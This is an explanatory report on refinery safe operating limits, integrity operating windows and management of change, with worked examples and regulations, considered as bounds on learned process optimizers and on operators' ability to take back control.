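# Safe operating limits, integrity operating windows and management of change as bounds on learned process optimizers

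## What limits already surround a running process unit?

Safe operating limits, integrity operating windows and management of change are three sets of rules that restrict how refineries and chemical plants run and alter their equipment. Safe operating limits guard against immediate danger, such as a vessel bursting. Integrity operating windows (IOWs) guard against mostly slow damage to equipment, such as corrosion and cracking. Management of change (MOC) guards against unreviewed changes. Engineers developed all three for plants run by people and conventional controllers. The same control rooms are now starting to use software that learns how to run a plant from data or simulation.

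A process unit is a group of vessels, pipes, pumps and heaters that carries out one step of production, such as distilling crude oil. One imaginary vessel, a steel reactor in which oil reacts with hydrogen-rich gas, is enough to show how the limits work. It is designed for a pressure of at most 300 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), or about twenty times atmospheric pressure. The numbers are illustrative, but real units follow the same general arrangement.

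### From the setpoint to the relief valve

The pressure in the reactor is a process variable, a quantity that instruments measure and that changes as the process runs. Temperatures, flows, liquid levels and compositions are also process variables. A controller holds the pressure at a setpoint, say 205 psig. When the reading drifts up to 207, the controller opens a valve on the gas outlet slightly, and when the reading falls, it closes the valve again. The instrument, controller and valve form a control loop, and a large unit has many of them. The board operator, who runs the unit from the control room, watches the loops on screens and can change a setpoint or switch a loop to manual and move the valve directly.

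Someone or something has to choose the setpoint of 205. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual hierarchy. At the top, a real-time optimizer chooses setpoints on economic grounds every few hours or days. Below it, a supervisory layer puts those setpoints into effect, usually with a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the process to forecast the results of its moves before making them. The regulatory loops at the bottom carry out the moves within seconds. Plant engineers often call the middle layer advanced process control (APC), and its strength is adjusting many setpoints together, close to the plant's constraints.

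A process unit usually makes the most money when it runs close to its constraints. Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues (2001), in *Self-optimizing control of a large-scale plant*, showed this for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test problem since the early 1990s. Once the product specifications are met, the plant has eight quantities left to choose in steady running. At the lowest-cost operating point, five of the eight are at a constraint, including reactor pressure, which is at its maximum. An optimizer can therefore reach a limit without any fault or bad design, and a good one will stay there if that is where profit is highest.

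Keeping further from a limit can also reduce production. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) used a later version of the same simulated plant, whose reactor normally runs at 2,705 kPa and shuts down at 3,000 kPa. In disturbances that would have tripped the plant under its basic control loops alone, the pressure peaked at an average of 2,797 kPa under conventional advanced control. A language model supervising the plant kept the average peak to 2,774 kPa by feeding in roughly 19% less raw material. That is a large loss of production for 23 kPa of extra margin, although a supervisor tuned to this plant might have achieved the same margin with a smaller loss.

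Everything so far belongs to control, whose job is to keep the plant running well. The remaining layers exist for when control fails.

The first of these limits is the alarm, which signals that a variable has crossed a set value and that a person should act. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, the alarm limits lie inside the shutdown limits, with a short delay and a small dead zone so that a reading hovering at the boundary does not set off the alarm repeatedly. Some alarms are formally counted as part of the plant's safety protection. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, covers these. Such an alarm function consists of a sensor, an annunciator, the operator's response, and the valve or other device through which the operator acts. If the plant's risk assessment relies on it to cut a risk by more than a factor of ten, the guidance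 classes the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system. Anything that makes the operator slower or less sure therefore weakens part of the plant's protection.

More commonly, a safety instrumented system is fully automatic. It has its own sensors, logic and shutdown valves, and when pressure reaches a set value, the trip point, it brings the process to a safe state. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a primer from a company that sells them, explains that alarms first alert the operator, and the safety system takes over if the operator cannot fix the problem. Separation from ordinary control is important. E2G's *Engineering 101*, from an engineering consultancy, warns that one failure can disable both layers if they share sensors, logic or valves. With proper separation, an optimizer that works through the control system has no route to the trip logic,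 though it can still push the plant toward a trip.

The last limit is the relief valve, a spring-loaded device that the process pressure itself opens, without software or a person. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Overpressure Protection Evaluation Guide* (2025) describes a gas system that runs at up to 40 psig, has a design pressure of 50 psig, and draws its gas through a regulator from a cylinder at 2,265 psig. If the regulator fails fully open, the cylinder's full pressure reaches the equipment. Because this single failure could overpressure the system, it needs a relief device.

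These layers protect a plant only while they are in service. *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes an accident at a plant that handled a slurry prone to solidifying if it stopped moving. The pressure control was in manual, which let the operator apply extra pressure to push the slurry through. The high-pressure interlock (an automatic shutdown) was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked after earlier openings. The accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. The site habitually switched off safeguards to keep production going, so the design drawings would have shown more protection than the plant had.

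### The nested limits

Each layer acts at its own value of the variable, and these values form nested limits around normal operation. The table lists only the high limits for the imaginary reactor. Most variables also have low limits, because too little flow or too low a level can be just as dangerous.

| Boundary | Pressure (psig) | Who or what acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Target range | 200–210 | The optimizer or operator picks a setpoint; the controller holds it |
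| Normal operating limit | 220 | The control system corrects; the board operator looks for the cause |
| Standard IOW limit | 230 | The operator brings pressure back within a set time; integrity engineers hear of it |
| Critical IOW limit, or safe operating limit | 250 | The operator acts at once, if necessary by shutting down |
| Trip point | 270 | The safety instrumented system shuts the unit down |
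| Design limit | 300 | The relief valve opens |

The gaps between the rows are as important as the rows because they give operators time to respond. Between 220 and 250 psig, operators have time to find out what is wrong. Between 250 and 270 psig, they may have time for one decisive action if the pressure is not rising fast. SAFTENG's *Excellent Advice from a Relief Valve Manufacturer*, a post on a practitioners' site, describes a recurring error in which a facility has a vessel rated at 300 psi with a relief valve set at 300 psi, and also records 300 psi as its safe upper limit. An operator at that plant would reach the limit just as the valve opened, with no time to respond.

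The two IOW rows come from Recommended Practice 584, a guidance document on integrity operating windows. The American Petroleum Institute publishes it to minimize "unexpected equipment degradation that could lead to loss of containment", meaning leaks and ruptures. It sorts limits into three levels by how quickly crossing them leads to harm. Jerold Danis, a metallurgist, gives examples from refining in CEP (2020), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Acid conditions at the top of a crude distillation tower can corrode it rapidly, so acidity there has a critical limit, often with an alarm. More sulfur in the feed speeds up corrosion above about 260 °C, but there is usually time to plan a response, so sulfur has a standard limit. Nitrogen in the feed can eventually lead to salts that pit the metal. Operators cannot readily control it, so specialists just track it against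 an informational limit. The pressure in the imaginary reactor has a standard limit because a higher pressure of hydrogen can accelerate corrosion.

A period beyond any of these limits is an excursion, and its duration can matter as much as its size. An hour at 235 psig may do the reactor no measurable harm, but a month might shorten its life by years. Neither would trigger a relief valve or trip. *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (Hall, 2024) describes these limits as coloured zones. In the green zone, equipment reaches its intended life. Operating in the yellow zone may shorten that life without posing an immediate safety risk. The orange zone marks the safe operating limit boundary, where operators must act immediately and engineers should afterwards assess whether the equipment is still fit for service.

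Companies do not always use the names in the table. According to Davis's *Implementing an ‘Integrity Operating Window’ Program*, they may call a critical IOW limit a safe operating limit or a safety critical limit, a standard limit a key operating limit or a reliability limit, and an informational limit a corrosion control limit. Some auditors dislike the phrase "safe operating limit". Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* points out that the US regulation uses only the terms "safe limits" and "operating limits", for two separate sets, and that the merged phrase suggests a limit was set for safety when it may have been set for product quality.

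The two terms refer to limits set at different points. In Chemical Processing's scheme, alarms and interlocks activate as the pressure approaches the safe limit, so that limit is an outer edge, sometimes with a buffer beyond it and sometimes without. The critical limit in the table lies further in, at a value where an operator can still act before the trip. Two plants could therefore both report staying within their safe operating limits while having operated at quite different distances from rupture. Anyone who gives an optimizer such a limit as a constraint needs to know which kind it is.

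Management of change governs who may change the limits in the table or the equipment they apply to. Raising the trip point from 270 to 280 psig is a change, and so is fitting an outlet valve of a different size. Under the US rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), the employer must consider the technical basis of a change and its effect on safety and health before making it. Swapping a worn valve for one that meets the same design specification is a replacement in kind and needs no such review.

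### Learned optimizers and human recoverability

A learned optimizer is software that chooses setpoints or valve positions using a model or policy (a rule that turns the plant's current state into an action) trained on plant data or simulation. It can work at more than one level of the control hierarchy. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* notes that a learned function can supply setpoints in place of the real-time optimizer, or a feedback law in place of the predictive controller. Some commercial units already run on such software.

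The category's boundaries are unclear. Engineers also fit the models inside ordinary predictive controllers to plant tests, but those models are typically sets of response curves that an engineer can inspect one by one, which is hard to do with a neural network's weights. Alhazmi's language model is another borderline case. It is allowed to adjust nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops or call up approved procedures, but not to move a valve directly. This is an optimizer's role, or close to it, but nobody trained the model on this plant. It works from a written description of the process and a summary of current readings.

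People still back up the automatic layers, whichever optimizer is in use. According to Alhazmi, when a severe disturbance or a failed instrument invalidates the assumptions behind those layers, the plant falls back on alarms, manual intervention by board operators, or the safety instrumented system. An automatic trip is a poor substitute for a competent crew because an emergency shutdown stops production and carries transient risks of its own. It also covers only the conditions that someone foresaw and built into the system.

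This fallback requires human recoverability, which means that the crew on shift could return the plant to a stable or safely shut-down state with the time, information and controls they have. This depends partly on whether the crew can notice a problem, work out its cause and act before the process becomes unrecoverable. A method for assessing control-room staffing from HSE (2001) covers part of this by comparing the longest time an operator spends away from the control room with the minimum time in which an "unrecoverable scenario" can develop. If the absence could be longer, the assessor asks how anyone would detect an alarm during it, and the plant fails if there is no way to do so.

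The same arithmetic applies to the operating pressure an optimizer chooses. Suppose the imaginary reactor loses cooling and its pressure climbs by 5 psi a minute. If it starts at 205 psig, the crew have nine minutes before it reaches the safe operating limit of 250. If the optimizer has been running it at 219 because that is more profitable, they have a little over six. Both starting pressures are inside the normal limit, and the table does not show the lost time. It also does not show whether the operators have moved that outlet valve by hand in the past year, or whether they understand why the optimizer had set the pressure at 219.

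Can safe operating limits, integrity operating windows and management of change bound an optimizer that has learned its own way of running the plant? If the plant stays within all three, will its operators still be able to take back control from the optimizer?

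## What does the law require of safe operating limits?

In the United States, the duty to write down limits like those of the imaginary reactor comes mainly from a federal rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, usually called the process safety management standard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued it in February 1992 after a series of disasters. OSHA's booklet on the rule, *Process Safety Management* (2000), cites the 1984 gas release in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, and a 1989 accident at Phillips Petroleum's plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23.

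The rule covers a plant that holds at least a threshold quantity of certain hazardous chemicals. More than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals each have their own threshold. For flammable gases, and for liquids that give off ignitable vapour below 37.8 °C, the threshold is 10,000 pounds in one location. A single road tanker of gasoline carries several times that amount, so refineries easily exceed the threshold. Connected vessels count as one process.

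Some sites are exempt, including retail facilities, oil and gas drilling, and remote facilities that employees visit only periodically. Automating a refinery until nobody worked there would not be enough to exempt it, because a remote facility must also be far from all other buildings, processes and people.

### Limits on paper and limits in procedures

Two paragraphs of the rule deal with limits. Under paragraph (d), according to the current eCFR text, the employer's technical file on the process must give safe upper and lower limits "for such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions". It must also evaluate the consequences of going outside them, including the effects on employees' safety and health. The employer must compile this file before starting the process hazard analysis, the team study of what can go wrong. If the original design information no longer exists, the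 employer may reconstruct it alongside the study.

Paragraph (f) requires written operating procedures with steps for seven phases: initial start-up, normal operations, temporary operations, emergency shutdown, emergency operations, normal shutdown, and start-up after a major overhaul or an emergency shutdown. The procedures must also state operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. The employer must certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate. The list includes no separate phase for a unit held idle between running and shutdown, as one at the Torrance refinery in California was before it exploded in 2015.

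The rule expressly requires written corrective steps only for the operating limits of paragraph (f), not for the safe limits of paragraph (d), where the danger is greater. However, Chemical Processing reports that OSHA's guidance treats emergency shutdown as the final corrective action. The procedures must state the conditions that require emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. An employer may add automatic trips, but it must still name people who can shut the unit down, whatever software chooses the setpoints.

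### What the employer decides

The rule gives no values for these limits and no method for calculating them. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) describes the standard as performance-based, meaning that it sets the required result and lets the employer decide how to achieve it. Equipment must comply with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", but the employer chooses which practices to apply, and these can be published codes or the company's own standards. The employer also chooses the method of hazard analysis. A common one is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen under deviations such as more flow, less flow or higher pressure.

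The rule also does not specify how far a limit should be from the point of failure, how long a variable may stay outside it, or how fast a variable may move while inside it. Employers keep their hazard analyses on file and show them to OSHA on request, but they do not submit their limits to the agency for approval.

Employers calculate and set their own limits, which matters once an optimizer is pushing the process against one, because the employer would then profit from loosening it. The main legal check is the management of change requirement in paragraph (l).

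### Deriving one entry in a limits table

The temperature of the imaginary reactor shows how engineers arrive at a limit. The figures are again illustrative.

Setting the limits starts with design data. Steel weakens as it gets hotter, so the vessel's 300 psig rating holds only up to a wall temperature of 425 °C. Thick steel can also crack suddenly under load when it is cold, so the manufacturer specifies that the wall must reach 120 °C before anyone raises the pressure above 75 psig.

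The reaction between oil and hydrogen also limits the temperature, because it gives off heat. Operators remove some of this heat by injecting cold hydrogen, called quench. Suppose laboratory tests show that above 410 °C, which is below the steel's limit, the reactions release heat faster than the quench can remove it. The temperature then climbs by itself, which is called a runaway reaction.

The hazard analysis then supplies a scenario. The team asks what would happen if the quench stopped, and estimates that the temperature would rise by 2 °C a minute. The crew would need ten minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause, and cut off the heater and the feed. The thermometer might also read 5 °C too low. The high limit is then:

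safe limit = runaway temperature − (rate of rise × response time) − instrument error

385 °C = 410 °C − (2 °C per minute × 10 minutes) − 5 °C

The table shows the finished entry, with the operating limits of paragraph (f) and the safe limits of paragraph (d) side by side.

| Reactor temperature | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limit, normal running | 330 °C | 370 °C |
| Consequence of deviation | Reaction slows; product fails its specification | Catalyst fouls faster; less time remains before 385 °C |
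| Corrective step | Raise heater firing; check feed rate | Increase quench; cut heater firing |
| Safe limit | 120 °C whenever pressure is above 75 psig | 385 °C |
| Consequence of deviation | Cold steel cracks; hydrogen and oil escape and may burn or explode, with deaths or burns among staff nearby | Runaway reaction overheats and ruptures the vessel; fire or explosion, with deaths or burns among staff nearby |
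| Corrective step | Stop raising pressure; vent to below 75 psig | Shut off heater and feed; release pressure to the flare |

Two of the inputs are less certain than they look. Reactions speed up as they get hotter, so a rise that begins at 2 °C a minute may reach 4 °C a minute before the crew has finished responding. Assuming a constant rate therefore overstates the time available, and a careful team would work from the measured curve or set a lower limit. The ten minutes is also only an estimate of how quickly people can respond. If the operators have let an optimizer run the reactor for several years and now need fifteen minutes to work out what has happened, the same formula gives 375 °C, but the table would still list 385 °C until someone repeated the calculation.

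The low safe limit also differs from the others because it depends on both temperature and pressure. It matters a great deal during start-up but hardly at all in normal running, when the wall is far hotter than 120 °C, so an optimizer that handles only normal running could omit it. An optimizer that also handles start-up would need the limit as a rule linking temperature and pressure, because with a fixed minimum temperature the plant could never start from cold.

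### What inspectors and auditors find

A large process may need hundreds of entries like this one. Chemical Processing's article, by two consultants who draw on audits, describes staff who write the limits table without looking at the hazard analysis, and so leave out variables that the analysis had tied to serious accidents. Some sites list their alarm settings as the limits, although engineers choose many of those settings for product quality. Other tables give the consequence of high pressure as "lifting the PSV" (opening the relief valve), but the entry should describe what happens if that safeguard fails.

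OSHA began a special inspection programme for refineries in June 2007 because refining had suffered more fatal or catastrophic releases than any other industry since the rule took effect. OSHA's *Attachment B Citation Summaries* lists proposed citations up to June 2008. According to these, one employer had set no safe limits for pressure, temperature or level in three distillation columns, and had not worked out the consequences of deviations. Another had a relief valve set at 270 psig on a heat exchanger with a working pressure of 150 psig. A third relied on a relief system designed in 1990 for lower production rates than the unit was running at.

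The third case bears most directly on optimizers, which plants often use to raise production. The relief system is sized for an assumed flow, and a unit can exceed that assumption while its pressure stays within every written limit. OSHA's 2017 document describes a similar problem at a refinery that had not resolved a hazard analysis team's recommendation to check how higher throughput in a crude oil unit would affect the relief system. In many of the cases OSHA cited, the unresolved recommendations were more than five years old.

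Inspectors also found that some refineries had no written operating procedures for some activities, and that in many instances operators departed from the procedures that did exist. OSHA chose the industry because of its safety record, and the citations do not show how many limits were sound. Given these findings, a team configuring an optimizer should check each limit against the design records before copying it from the table.

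### The EPA, California, Britain and the European Union

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, the Risk Management Program, to protect the public and the environment beyond the plant fence. For processes in its strictest tier, the current text on eCFR repeats OSHA's wording on safe upper and lower limits and the duty to evaluate consequences, but omits the phrase about employees. eCFR's *Operating procedures*, in the same rule, also repeats the requirement to state operating limits, consequences and corrective steps. The middle tier has a shorter version, which in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still includes safe upper and lower temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions. A plant under both agencies can therefore keep one limits table.

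Recent disputes over the EPA rule have been about other provisions. Amendments in 2024 added several requirements, including ones on safer technology, outside audits and employee participation. In March 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider the amendments, and in February 2026 it published *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, a proposal to withdraw or narrow many of them. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a law firm's summary, notes that several of the affected duties are due to begin in May 2027. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), from another law firm, reports about 31,000 public comments and a final rule expected late in 2026. Until then the existing text applies. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the change as a proposal in late September,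 and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

Nothing in Spencer Fane's account suggests that the proposal would change the requirement for safe limits, but the proposal would remove the 2024 provisions on stop-work authority, which lets employees halt work they judge dangerous. A crew might need that authority if an optimizer kept a unit running when the crew thought it was unsafe.

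California's refinery rule, as published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, defines a "major change" to include "any operational change outside of established safe operating limits". The EPA's definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) is narrower on this point, as it includes a change in process chemistry that alters the safe operating limits. Under California's wording, a refinery that let an optimizer run a unit beyond its limits would be making a major change even if the chemistry and equipment stayed the same.

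The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 and Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, which brought the directive into British law and remain in force, require operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. Operators also need a safety management system that includes procedures for safe operation. Sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must submit a safety report that demonstrates how they do this. The authorities examine the report and can prohibit operation if the measures are seriously deficient. Unlike paragraph (d), neither the directive nor the regulations have a provision that requires a list of safe upper and lower limits.

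The American approach makes it easier to check that a limit exists, since an inspector can ask to see the table. The European approach gives the authorities more opportunity to question the reasoning behind a limit before an accident. A safety report would naturally cover an optimizer's effect on the ten-minute response time in the worked example, whereas an American employer could fill in every column of the limits table without mentioning it.

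### Counting excursions

OSHA's rule requires employers to investigate incidents that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, but it does not require them to count how often a variable goes outside a limit. That practice comes from the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, a voluntary document on safety indicators first published in 2010.

The document sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count leaks and other unplanned releases, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 counts events that challenged a safeguard, including excursions beyond safe operating limits and activations of trips and relief valves. Tier 4 covers day-to-day discipline, such as whether staff complete safety-critical maintenance on time. Excursions are far more frequent than serious leaks, so plant staff can spot a bad trend in them early.

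When one failure pushes several variables beyond their limits, each counts as a separate event. Repeated crossings by a single variable hovering around its limit count as one event. This keeps a noisy reading from inflating the total, but the count alone gives little idea of how long the plant spent near or beyond the limit.

The count also depends on where the employer set the limit. If the reactor's high limit moved from 385 to 395 °C, the number of excursions would fall even though the reactor ran as before, so the figures are more useful for following one plant over time than for comparing companies. They are an especially weak test of an optimizer, because a controller that held the reactor at 384 °C all year would record no excursions, while a crew that normally ran at 360 °C and once reached 386 °C would record one. An assessment of an optimizer based on excursions should also consider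 how much time it spends close to the limit.

### Texas City

The American Petroleum Institute wrote the practice after a recommendation from the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The recommendation followed the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. A cloud of hydrocarbon vapour reached an idling truck and ignited. ISHN's trade magazine article *OSHA process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* reports that the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

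Operators were filling a distillation tower about 170 feet tall as the unit started up after maintenance. The tower's level gauge covered only about the bottom nine feet, and the written procedure called for a level of 50% on the gauge. The operators filled the tower past the top of the gauge. For more than three hours, liquid flowed in without any flowing out. Shortly before the accident, the gauge showed less than ten feet and falling, while the true level was above 150 feet. The tower overflowed into its relief system, which discharged through a stack open to the air.

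The Board's investigators also examined records of the unit's earlier start-ups over about five years. In most of them the level had risen above the gauge's range, and in several the pressure had risen well above normal. Operators overfilled because a sudden drop in level during start-up could cut the flow of liquid through the heating furnace and damage it. Managers had neither investigated these start-ups as near misses nor corrected the procedure. Each start-up that ended without harm made the next seem more normal, and the crew, who regularly exceeded the written limit, stopped treating it as a warning.

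Liquid level, the variable that mattered most at Texas City, is not among the four examples in paragraph (d). The words "such items as" allow for other variables, and OSHA's later citation for missing safe levels shows that the agency reads the rule that way. But the employer still has to recognise which variables need a limit.

Software trained on the start-up records to imitate the operators would have learned to overfill the tower, because the operators usually overfilled it and every earlier start-up in the data had ended without a disaster. To prevent this, engineers would have had to give the software the 50% level as a separate constraint and a gauge that could measure the level above nine feet.

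## How is an integrity operating window set and enforced?

The tower at Texas City overflowed within hours of passing its limit, but a corroding pipe can lose a fraction of a millimetre of steel each year and leak a decade later, when the people who chose the operating temperature have moved to other jobs. The board operator cannot see this corrosion on a screen, so engineers who know how metals fail have to turn that knowledge into numerical limits that operators can follow.

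### From company envelopes to RP 584

Some refiners wrote such numbers down long before the industry had a common document. *Creating Materials Envelope Statements for Petroleum Refining Operating Units* (Danis and Gysbers, 1998) describes how to draw up a "materials envelope" for a refinery unit. Specialists confirm which metals the unit is made of and what conditions each part will meet, then work out which few variables limit how the unit can run. Refineries needed the method because they kept changing their crude oils and optimizing their units, and these changes were already among the leading causes of reliability problems and unplanned maintenance costs. Other companies called their versions materials operating envelopes or reliability operating limits.

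The American Petroleum Institute (API) then began work on a shared version. *New and Revised API Inspection Standards in Progress* (Reynolds, 2011) listed it as one of three new recommended practices. The first edition of Recommended Practice 584, *Integrity Operating Windows* (API, 2014), had 35 pages and applied to refineries and petrochemical plants. The second edition (API, 2021) has 69 pages and applies to process facilities in general. One annex lists variables that may need windows in some example units. Another, added in 2021, covers barriers to successful implementation.

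Both editions of RP 584 set out a method and, like OSHA's rule, leave the values to the company. Neither is meant to give a complete list of windows that a plant could copy. RP 584 has no legal force of its own, but an employer can adopt it as one of the good engineering practices that OSHA's rule requires.

API's *Standards Plan* lists a third edition of RP 584 among the documents in development. API usually updates its inspection standards about every five years, so the new edition is due around the end of 2026. API's *Program Schedule* (2026) for the spring standards meeting included an hour on RP 584 on 5 May, and the autumn schedule included two hours on 10 November. API had no ballot open on RP 584 at the start of June. The third edition does not appear to have come out by early December, which leaves the 2021 text in force.

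### Building a window

In the second edition, API defines integrity operating windows as limits on process variables that can affect equipment integrity if operation deviates from them "for a predetermined period of time". A crude distillation unit, which heats crude oil in a furnace and separates it by boiling point in a tall tower, illustrates how these limits are set.

Setting an integrity operating window starts with identifying damage mechanisms. Davis describes how a team of specialists divides the unit into groups of equipment with similar metals, conditions and ways of failing, and colours each group on the flow diagram. The top of the tower is one group. Crude oil contains salts, some of which release hydrogen chloride when heated. The gas rises through the tower and dissolves in the first drops of water that condense at the top, forming an acid that attacks carbon steel.

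The team then looks for variables that drive the damage or reveal it. For the top of the tower, a good one is the pH of the water that collects in the overhead drum (a lower pH means more acidic water). Operators can raise the pH by injecting more neutralizing chemical and dilute the acid by injecting more wash water. Elsewhere in the unit, the team might choose temperature, flow, or the amount of sulfur or chloride in a stream.

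Engineers then set the limits, for which they can draw on laboratory tests, published corrosion rates and the plant's own inspection records. Suppose they choose a normal pH range of 5.5 to 6.5 and a critical limit of 4.5. The range also needs an upper end because too much neutralizer can form corrosive salts.

The team also ranks each possible failure by its likelihood and consequences, often taking the consequences from the process hazard analysis. In Davis's scheme, a high risk calls for a critical limit, a medium risk for a standard limit and a low risk for an informational one. Davis also has the team consider how long serious damage would take to develop, as well as how severe it would be. For example, a burst furnace tube is a high risk because it can start a serious fire, but slight overheating may take months to burst the tube, so operators don't need to act within the minute. Two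 competent teams could weigh severity and time differently and give the same variable different levels.

The team checks which instruments and alarms exist, because a limit is useful only if the plant can tell when it has crossed it. Many windows depend on variables that no instrument measures continuously, so staff have to take samples to the laboratory. If they sample the overhead water once a week, the pH could stay below 4.5 for almost seven days before anyone found out. A critical limit requires an immediate response, so the plant could not treat this one as critical unless it installed a pH meter or sampled much more often. The plant also needs enough readings to know what is normal, and some refiners collect at least twelve before they rely on a baseline.

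The team then writes down the response to each excursion, who carries it out and how soon, and the plant trains its staff. Davis (2024) writes in *Managing Asset Integrity Risk by Integration of Integrity Operating Windows (IOW)* that the programme, once running, should at least tell operators when a limit was violated, for how long and by how much. One unit can produce more of this data than anyone will read, so many plants would do well to send notices only when a variable crosses a critical or standard limit, and to review every variable together each quarter to catch slow drift toward a limit.

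Finally, the team revises the windows. The best opportunity is a turnaround, the major shutdown every few years when inspectors can look inside the equipment. If they find damage that nobody predicted, a window is missing or set in the wrong place. If they find no damage, managers may want to drop a limit to save on sampling, although that limit may be the reason the metal is still sound.

### The three levels on a crude unit

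Overhead acidity, feed sulfur and feed nitrogen differ in who responds and how quickly.

| Variable | Damage | Level | Response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pH of the overhead water | Acid corrodes the top of the tower and nearby pipes | Critical | Operator checks the neutralizer pump, then adds neutralizer or wash water | None; act at once |
| Sulfur in the feed | Sulfur compounds thin steel hotter than about 260 °C | Standard | Planners change the crude blend; inspectors measure the hottest pipes | Days or weeks |
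| Nitrogen in the feed | Nitrogen becomes ammonia in later units and forms salts that pit the metal | Informational | Specialists follow the trend and adjust inspection plans | No fixed time |

A refinery can tolerate high sulfur for a few weeks but not for a few years, as an example with illustrative figures shows. Inspectors expect the hottest pipe in the unit to thin by 0.2 mm a year. It has 2 mm of metal to spare, enough for ten years, and they plan to measure it again after five. The refinery then switches to a cheaper crude with more sulfur, and the pipe thins twice as fast. Two weeks on this crude remove about 0.015 mm, which hardly matters. If the refinery stays on it, though, the spare metal is gone after five years, when the next measurement is due.

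The inspection date was sound for the old crude. Many refineries set such dates by risk-based inspection, in which they estimate how fast each item will deteriorate and inspect the riskiest items most often. These estimates assume certain operating conditions, and the windows keep the unit within those conditions or warn the inspectors when it has left them. Davis points out that the people responsible for equipment integrity do not always hear about process changes, and that even a slight rise in temperature can speed up corrosion significantly. An optimizer that adjusts temperatures every few minutes makes many more such changes than a planner who picks a new crude once a month.

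### Heater tubes and the need for a duration

Davis's example of a standard limit is the skin temperature of a heater tube, which is the temperature of the metal at its outer surface. In a refinery furnace, oil flows through steel tubes while burners heat them from outside. Over time, coke, a hard carbon deposit, can build up inside a tube and insulate the oil from the heat. Operators or software then have to fire the burners harder to keep the oil at the same temperature, which makes the metal hotter. Reynolds (2020), in *Reynolds Wrap Up*, reported that API was also adding a section on heater-tube windows to its separate guidance on inspecting heaters.

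The damage mechanism here is creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load. A tube under pressure swells slightly year after year until it splits. Engineers often estimate how long this will take with the Larson-Miller relation, published in 1952. Creep speeds up with temperature in much the same way as a chemical reaction does, so the logarithm of the time to rupture, *t*, follows a straight line when plotted against 1/*T*:

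log₁₀ *t* = *P*/*T* − *C*

Here *T* is the absolute temperature in kelvins and *t* is in hours. The number *C* is about 20 for many steels, and *P* depends on the type of steel and the stress on it. Rearranging gives the usual form:

*T*(20 + log₁₀ *t*) = *P*

Take a tube that would last 100,000 hours, or a little over eleven years, at 900 K (627 °C). The logarithm of 100,000 is 5, so:

*P* = 900 × (20 + 5) = 22,500

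The steel and the pressure stay the same at 920 K, and so does *P*:

20 + log₁₀ *t* = 22,500 / 920 = 24.457

log₁₀ *t* = 4.457, so *t* ≈ 28,600 hours

A rise of 20 K, about 2% on the absolute scale, cuts the tube's life from over eleven years to a little over three.

A tube's temperature varies in service, so engineers usually add up the fractions of its life used at each temperature. Five hundred hours at 900 K use 500/100,000, or 0.5%, of the tube's life. The same 500 hours at 920 K use 500/28,600, or about 1.75%. Engineers estimate that the tube will fail when the fractions add up to 100%.

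The owner can then calculate how long an excursion may last. Suppose the owner is willing to use 10% of the tube's life each year. A year (8,760 hours) at 900 K uses 8.76%, which leaves 1.24% for hotter running. The last column below gives the time per year that the tube could spend at each higher temperature if it spent the rest of the year at 900 K.

| Metal temperature | Life if held there | Life used in 500 hours | Time allowed per year |
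|---|---|---|---|
| 900 K | 100,000 hours | 0.5% | All year |
| 920 K | 28,600 hours | 1.75% | About 500 hours |
| 940 K | 8,600 hours | 5.8% | About 117 hours |
| 960 K | 2,700 hours | 18% | About 35 hours |
| 1,050 K | 27 hours | The tube fails | About 20 minutes |

A limit of 920 K with no stated duration could be too strict or too lax. Operators might cut production to avoid a ten-minute peak that does almost no harm, or they might run above the limit all winter and use up a large part of the tube's life. The table also shows how one variable can have both a standard and a critical limit. At 920 K the crew have weeks to find a remedy, so a standard limit is suitable. At 1,050 K, which a tube might reach if a flame touched it, they have only minutes, so the limit has to be critical.

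The times in the last column are alternatives, because every excursion uses part of the same 1.24%. A tube that has spent 500 hours at 920 K has used the whole allowance and cannot also run at 940 K that year without exceeding it. The most exact window for creep would therefore be a running total of life used, which a computer can calculate from the temperature record. An operator cannot easily keep that total in mind, so a temperature and a number of hours are a workable substitute.

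They can still mislead, just as excursion counts can. Suppose two furnaces have identical tubes and a standard limit of 910 K. In one, the crew hold the metal at 900 K except for one 500-hour excursion to 920 K, which they have to explain. They use 10% of the tubes' life that year. In the other, an optimizer holds the metal at 909 K all year and uses 15.5% of the tubes' life without crossing the limit.

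Checking only the average temperature can also miss damage. A tube that spends half its time at 880 K and half at 920 K has an average temperature of 900 K, but the hotter hours shorten its life far more than the cooler hours extend it, so the tube lasts about 53,000 hours instead of 100,000.

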